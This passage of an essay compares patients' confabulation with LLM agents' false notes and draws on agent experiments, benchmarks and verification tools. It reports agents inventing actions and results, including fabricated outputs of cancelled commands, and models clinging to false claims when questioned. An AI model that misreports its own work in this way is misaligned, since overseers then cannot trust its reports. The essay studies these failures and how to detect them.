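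Even in ALFWorld, the agent had more information than just the final verdict, because every "Nothing happens" was already in the log that the model read before writing its reflection. The extraction program only made the existing evidence more prominent. If this really changed the agent's plans, some false explanations may persist because the model makes poor use of what it has already read.

### Later models

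Dixit and colleagues also ran ordinary Reflexion with gpt-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. All 142 of its reflections named the right object, so the strangest error in the old logs disappeared. But the repetition rate was still 0.53, and the agent solved only two chores. In one chore, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice, then typed similar planning text as commands. The game returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine attempts.

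An agent can therefore repeat useless notes without being wrong about its task. So the repetition rate measures how stuck an agent is, but it is a poor measure of how firmly the agent holds a false belief.

By the standards of 2026, gpt-4o-mini is also an old model, so the study can't show how often current agents hold on to false notes. Researchers still use the method, though. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-control agent that keeps at most three reflections, as the original did. The overgeneral lessons that Zhang and colleagues studied also harmed GPT-5.5, a more recent model, but those lessons were not false beliefs about what the task was.

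Dixit and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in systems such as ExpeL, which turn reflections into rules and apply them to many tasks. A false rule could affect all of those tasks, not just one chore as a false reflection does in ALFWorld. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Knowing the truth and acting on something else

The task statement contradicted the notes about the tomato every time the agent began again. Patients also hear the truth repeatedly, but the woman in Bern did not accept it. Henry came closer to accepting it when he agreed that his story about his marriage was a little strange, but he was only answering questions and did not act on the story.

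A patient might acknowledge the truth and still act on a false belief. Suppose a woman who believes her son is a baby agrees that he is 30, and a few minutes later packs a suitcase to go home and feed him. She may have forgotten the conversation, or she may remember it and still feel that the baby is waiting.

The logs don't show that the agent in the mug chore ever acknowledged the truth, so it may not have the same problem. A sentence in the context window is available to the model, but the model may make little use of it. Dixit and colleagues could have checked by asking the agent to state its task before each attempt. An agent that answered "put a cool mug in the coffee machine" and then searched for a tomato would closely resemble the woman, while one that answered "tomato" would be more like a patient who doesn't accept the correction.

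The later model named the right object in every reflection. Its mistake was in how to carry out the task, and the paper does not report that it looked for any other object. This is more like a patient who knows that she is in hospital but can't find the exit than one who knows it and still leaves for work.

Amnesia can't explain the agent's false reflections either, because the model's input included the log of the failed attempt each time it wrote one. The agents resemble the patients more closely in how they respond to failure. Schnider's patients do not learn from disappointment, which he attributes to a failure of extinction, and the agents kept returning to plans that had not worked. But the software reported the failures to the agents, and the two sample reflections in the prompt both begin by describing a mistake. The agents had trouble finding the right explanation for a failure they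 had already described.

An experimenter can also delete an agent's notes, which nobody can do with a patient's memories. Because the model doesn't change between attempts, a false belief that exists only in the notes should disappear with them. If the agent kept looking for a tomato after its notes were deleted, the cause would have to be in the model, the prompt or other software. A deleted entry can still return. An agent that loses its false entry about the backup still has a checklist with a blank beside "backup tested before transfer", and it may fill in the blank the same way again.

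## Testing and correcting patients and agents

Doctors can't delete a false memory, so they have to change what the patient does with it. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017), Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues found only two earlier attempts, each with a single patient. One patient practised pressing a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, because his therapists expected better self-monitoring to reduce his confabulations too. The other kept a diary, and therapists compared its false entries with the facts. Both patients improved, but the treatments took 51 and 76 sessions.

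### A trial in Granada

Triviño and colleagues enrolled 20 patients at a hospital in Granada, Spain, who had confabulated for at least three months without improving, according to relatives or doctors. All 20 acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to leave for work, and staff had to restrain paralysed patients who tried to get up. Half had had a stroke on the right side of the brain, and only three had had an ACoA aneurysm. The trial excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so its results may not apply to Korsakoff patients such as C.

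Each patient had nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, he learned 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a short news story, a photograph of himself at a wedding or an animal he had to imagine. He recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. He also had to say whether he had seen, heard or imagined each one, and whether it came from him or the therapist. After each recall, the therapist went through all his answers and showed him the original material again, so he could see which were wrong. She also told him to think before answering and said that "not answering is better than guessing".

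Ten patients started treatment immediately, and ten waited three weeks. The allocation was not random. The head of the department first assigned patients alternately as they arrived, but some of those on the waiting list left hospital before their treatment. After that, patients from the city of Granada went on the waiting list and those from other towns started immediately. Five of the ten waiting patients eventually received treatment.

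All patients took a similar memory test twice, three weeks apart, without feedback and with items that did not appear in the treatment sessions.

| Average score | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The five waiting patients who then received treatment also improved, averaging 11.0 confabulations afterwards. According to relatives and therapists, 13 of the 15 treated patients stopped acting on their confabulations, and the other two acted on them at most once a week.

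Such a large change is unlikely to be natural recovery, because the waiting patients got slightly worse and improved only after treatment. But they did not get comparable attention from a therapist while they waited, and that attention could account for some of the benefit. The therapist who wrote down the patients' answers also knew who had been treated. The relatives' reports are more credible because, although relatives knew the patient had been treated, they did not know the treatment was aimed at confabulation. Triviño and colleagues acknowledge that analysing the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest may also have introduced bias.

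There is little evidence that the effect lasts, and the claim that the benefit persisted for 18 months depends on one patient. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations three months after treatment, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months.

### Why the patients improved

Triviño and colleagues think the patients could still check their memories but didn't. They argue that if the injury had destroyed this ability, nobody could have rebuilt it in three weeks. Healthy people check a memory when several possible memories compete or when they feel unsure. In a confabulating patient, one memory may dominate so early that he feels no doubt and sees no reason to check. The sessions may have taught him to check anyway.

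Other test results partly support this. In a word-list test, the treated patients' intrusions fell from an average of 11.8 to 5.4, and they mistook fewer new words for old ones, but they recalled hardly any more of the list than before. They had apparently become better at rejecting wrong words, though their memory was still poor.

Better rejection of false answers can't fully explain the improvement, because patients who had learned only that should have left more questions unanswered. These patients gave about 21 more correct answers, nearly matching the drop of 22 in confabulations. They may have searched again after rejecting a wrong answer, as healthy people do in Moscovitch's model, or paid closer attention while learning the items. Triviño and colleagues suspect an attention problem. When they showed patients a picture of a table with a missing leg and asked what was missing, almost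 all named something else, such as a tablecloth or a vase.

The treatment combined feedback, questions about sources and advice to think first, so the trial can't show which part helped. The patients heard that advice repeatedly and still made fewer errors, which eases the concern raised by Ciaramelli and colleagues' distraction experiment that telling patients to think harder could backfire.

### Contradicting a false memory

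StatPearls warns that presenting patients with contradictory information may lead them to confabulate more, because they try to explain their accounts. The page cites no study for this, but Henry's claim that his children were adopted is an example. Triviño and colleagues also write that confabulation sometimes increases when relatives contradict patients unsystematically. They suggest that relatives can rarely prove a memory false, and that patients may trust a therapist more.

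The warning and the trial are compatible. The therapist contradicted the patients about a picture they had seen minutes earlier, and she could show it to them again. If a woman believes that she has a baby at home, her daughter can't settle the matter so easily, and the belief means far more to the woman than a guitar does. The trial therefore supports regular, calm correction with the evidence at hand. It doesn't show that arguing with a patient about her children would help, and it didn't compare contradiction with and without proof.

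Claudius and o3 also held on to false claims when people questioned them. Showing an agent the execution record might work better than telling it that it is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting the same false entry in many agents' notes, then telling half of the agents that the entry is wrong and showing the other half the relevant part of the record. They would count how many agents in each group drop the entry and how many invent something new to defend it.

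### Three tests for an agent's notes

Researchers could adapt three of the clinical methods to agents if they have a complete execution record. In the first proposed test, an agent would do a long job, go through compaction and then answer questions from its notes. A second copy would answer the same questions with access to the record. Errors that only the first copy makes probably come from missing history.

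The simplest test would be to ask an agent about events that never happened, as Schnider and colleagues did with made-up people and places. For example, a tester could ask what Monday's backup test showed when none was run that day. The test should also include questions about real events, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by always answering "no record". An agent that invents answers about both routine and unusual events would fit the gap-filling account, but one that invents only routine events is probably following a script.

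To look for the influence of habit, the tester could have the agent run the same check after each of ten changes, then prevent it from running the check after the eleventh. If the agent reports the eleventh check more often than an agent that has never run any, its routine has influenced the report, as Dalla Barba's theory would predict. The tester could also penalise errors. If the agent is guessing for points, which is the nearest equivalent to confabulating out of embarrassment, the penalty should make inventions rarer.

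A second test would mix true statements about events with plausible and implausible false ones, as Gilboa and Kan and their colleagues did with patients. A plausible false statement might be that the agent restored the backup on Monday, and an implausible one that it drove to the data centre to replace a disk. The agent would accept or reject each statement and rate its confidence from 0 to 100, whereas Gilboa's patients had only two levels of confidence to choose from.

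Suppose two agents judge 120 statements each, with these invented results:

| Type of statement | Number | Accepted by agent A | Accepted by agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 45 (75%) | 54 (90%) |
| Plausible but false | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
| Implausible and false | 30 | 3 (10%) | 12 (40%) |

Agent A judges 45 + 15 + 27 = 87 statements correctly, and agent B judges 54 + 15 + 18 = 87 correctly, so both are right 72.5% of the time. But agent A misses more real events and raises fewer false alarms. Its hit rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 75% and its false alarm rate is 18 ÷ 60 = 30%, compared with 54 ÷ 60 = 90% and 27 ÷ 60 = 45% for agent B.

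Agent A resembles Kan's non-confabulating patients, who had trouble mainly with the close substitutes. Agent B also accepts many absurd statements, as the confabulating patients did, which would support the idea that its quick check has failed. A general preference for "yes" is a less likely explanation, since it should also have made agent B accept more plausible false statements than agent A did. The tester could check this by including negative statements, such as "The agent did not restore the backup on Monday". An agent that agrees with whatever it reads would accept both a statement and its opposite.

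Confidence is most informative for the statements that an agent accepts. Rejecting the disk replacement is easy, and many easy rejections would raise the average confidence for correct answers. Suppose agent A's average confidence is 82 for hits and 61 for false alarms, while agent B's is 88 and 86. Agent A's ratings would help a reader decide which entries to doubt, but agent B's would be almost useless, like those of Gilboa's confabulating patients. The comparison still wouldn't show that agent B has anything like a feeling of rightness, because a model may have learned to give high ratings whatever its internal state.

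The third test would follow Schnider's repeated picture task. An agent moves customer data for one company, then does the same for another, and afterwards has to say which statements describe events from the second job. Some statements describe events from the first job only, and others describe events from neither. If the agent accepts 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the difference of 30 percentage points reflects confusion between the jobs. If it accepts both kinds equally often, it is inventing or guessing rather than confusing the two jobs.

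A large difference would look like the errors of Schnider's patients but could have a simpler cause, such as notes that don't name the job. To check for this, the tester should repeat the test with a date and company name on every entry. If the confusion disappears, the notes lacked information the agent could use. If it continues, the comparison becomes closer, because a calendar doesn't cure the patients either. The tester could also check whether the agent acts on the confusion, for instance by skipping the backup test in the second job because it ran one in the first.

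### Benchmarks that accept "no record"

A few benchmarks reward a language model for answering that it has too little information. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, had models read the first part of a made-up device log and answer questions such as which channel a device was using at a given time. If that part did not settle the question, the correct answer was "undetermined". To prove that a question had no certain answer, the researchers created a second log with an identical first part but a different answer.

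Xue and colleagues explained the rule in the prompt, but the models rarely followed it. On 203 questions that the visible text could not settle, Qwen3-32B answered "undetermined" 7 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21 times. Their other answers matched the full log in 87 and 85 cases. A benchmark that only checked answers against the full log would have marked more than 40% of each model's answers as correct, although the models had no adequate basis for them. When the researchers replaced the decisive result with the word "WITHHELD" in a further experiment, Qwen3-32B still gave a definite answer in nearly all of 160 cases.

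Neither model used step-by-step reasoning in these tests, so both might do better in normal use. The error is also milder than inventing a backup test, because a model that gives the last visible channel may only be assuming that nothing changed afterwards.

Memory systems seem to do better when they have no relevant information. Chen and colleagues' HaluMem included 828 questions about details the user had never mentioned and 769 that contained a false premise, and the systems did better on these than on most other types. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast resembles one in the patients, who seldom explained who Princess Lolita was yet confabulated about yesterday, so having part of the answer may make a false answer more likely.

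A system can also score well on tests for false memories by storing almost nothing. In HaluMem's longer conversations, the memory system Mem0 left out 88% of the planted false details but stored only 3% of the facts it should have. MemOS stored 82% of the facts but also most of the false details.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing agents on their own past. Its 451 questions concern up to 500 earlier runs by agents working on websites, and some contain a false premise that the system has to notice. The main results don't include a separate score for those questions. The original LongMemEval, as described in *DeferMem*, has 30 questions with false premises, but they concern conversations with a user. None of these benchmarks compares a working agent's account of what it did on a given day with that agent's own execution record.

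Other benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build up a memory over many conversations and answer questions from it. Every question has an answer somewhere in the conversations, and a model that declines to answer scores zero. But if the model failed to store the answer, "I don't know" is an accurate report of what its memory contains.

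Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 42% of the questions and answered 42% correctly. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 16% and answered 62% correctly, but a quarter of those correct answers were not supported by the memories it was given. If only supported answers count, its lead over Gemini shrinks from 19 percentage points to 6.

### Remedies for different faults

If an agent writes a false entry because its history is missing, the obvious remedy is to keep the execution record where the agent can search it. Wu and colleagues tested a related case, a memory system that kept excerpts from the original runs, descriptions of what each action had changed, and notes on useful procedures. Removing the excerpts reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 42.3% with 100 past runs, and from 57.0% to 33.5% with about 500. Removing the notes on procedures reduced it less, to 57.9% with 100 runs and 49.9% with about 500.

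These figures measure how many questions the system answered correctly, not how often it invented something. Access to the record helps only if the agent uses it, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent benefit.

Linking each note to the record addresses invented actions more directly. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that issues a signed receipt each time an agent uses a tool, then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. The false backup entry would fail this check because no receipt exists for a restore on Monday. Each receipt also contains facts from the tool's output, so the check could catch an entry that gives 14,000 skipped customers when the output showed 1,400.

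An agent could still cite a genuine receipt for the wrong restore, so the software would also need to check the date and project. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes tying each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the version of the source and the actions that came before. This could also help when a note about a backup was true when written but is now out of date.

Receipts cover only what happens through the agent's tools. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), testing whether a log is complete requires a second record that the agent does not write, and the test cannot check events missing from that record. If the support team agreed by telephone to leave out the skipped customers, the execution record would not show it, and that absence would not prove the entry false. Detecting invented user messages also requires a separate record of what the user typed.

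Agents that guess need a way to leave an entry blank. A checklist could accept "no record", but Xue and colleagues found that models seldom used such an option even with clear instructions. Whoever scores the checklist would probably also have to penalise a false entry more than a blank, as Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests in general. Neither group tested this on an agent's own notes. The patients in Granada were also told that a blank was better than a guess, but they saw proof of their errors in every session.

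The best way to stop an agent from recording doubtful conclusions as facts may be to keep events and interpretations separate in its notes. The surrounding software could fill one section directly from the execution record, and the model could write its interpretations in another. Kwon's small experiment offers some support, since only the verbatim store preserved the doubts, but it did not test whether this separation prevents invented events.

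Some false entries will get through anyway, so something other than the model that wrote the notes should check them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that logs every command in files the agent can read but not change. After the session, a program compares these logs with the agent's own list of steps. A step with no matching command may be invented. The program can't verify the agent's account of its reasoning, because the logs contain only actions.

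A second language model can check log entries that are worded too loosely for a program to check. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives instructions for this, such as looking for data invented after a failed tool call and tracing specific figures to their source. Such a check would suit the reported cases of Claude Code inventing the results of cancelled commands.

A model used as a checker can also make mistakes. Xue and colleagues had a model judge 1,920 constructed answers, and it was right about 99.4% of them, but it twice approved a definite answer when the information needed to decide was missing. An ordinary program judged all 1,920 correctly, though only because the answers followed a fixed format. So it makes sense to have a program check whether a command ran and what it returned, and to use a model for the rest.

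The checker also needs the option of answering "no record". If it had to call every entry true or false, it too would be guessing when the evidence was insufficient. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) applies a checking method to 1,392 records from past agent evaluations and concludes that the evidence sometimes justifies only abstention.

A correct check doesn't guarantee better work either. When Dixit and colleagues had software supply an agent with its past failures, the agent repeated itself less but solved only one more chore. A check at the end of the week would find the false backup entry only after the agent had deleted the old system. Before any step that the agent can't undo, the software should therefore require a matching entry in the execution record and, if there is none, make the agent run the test.
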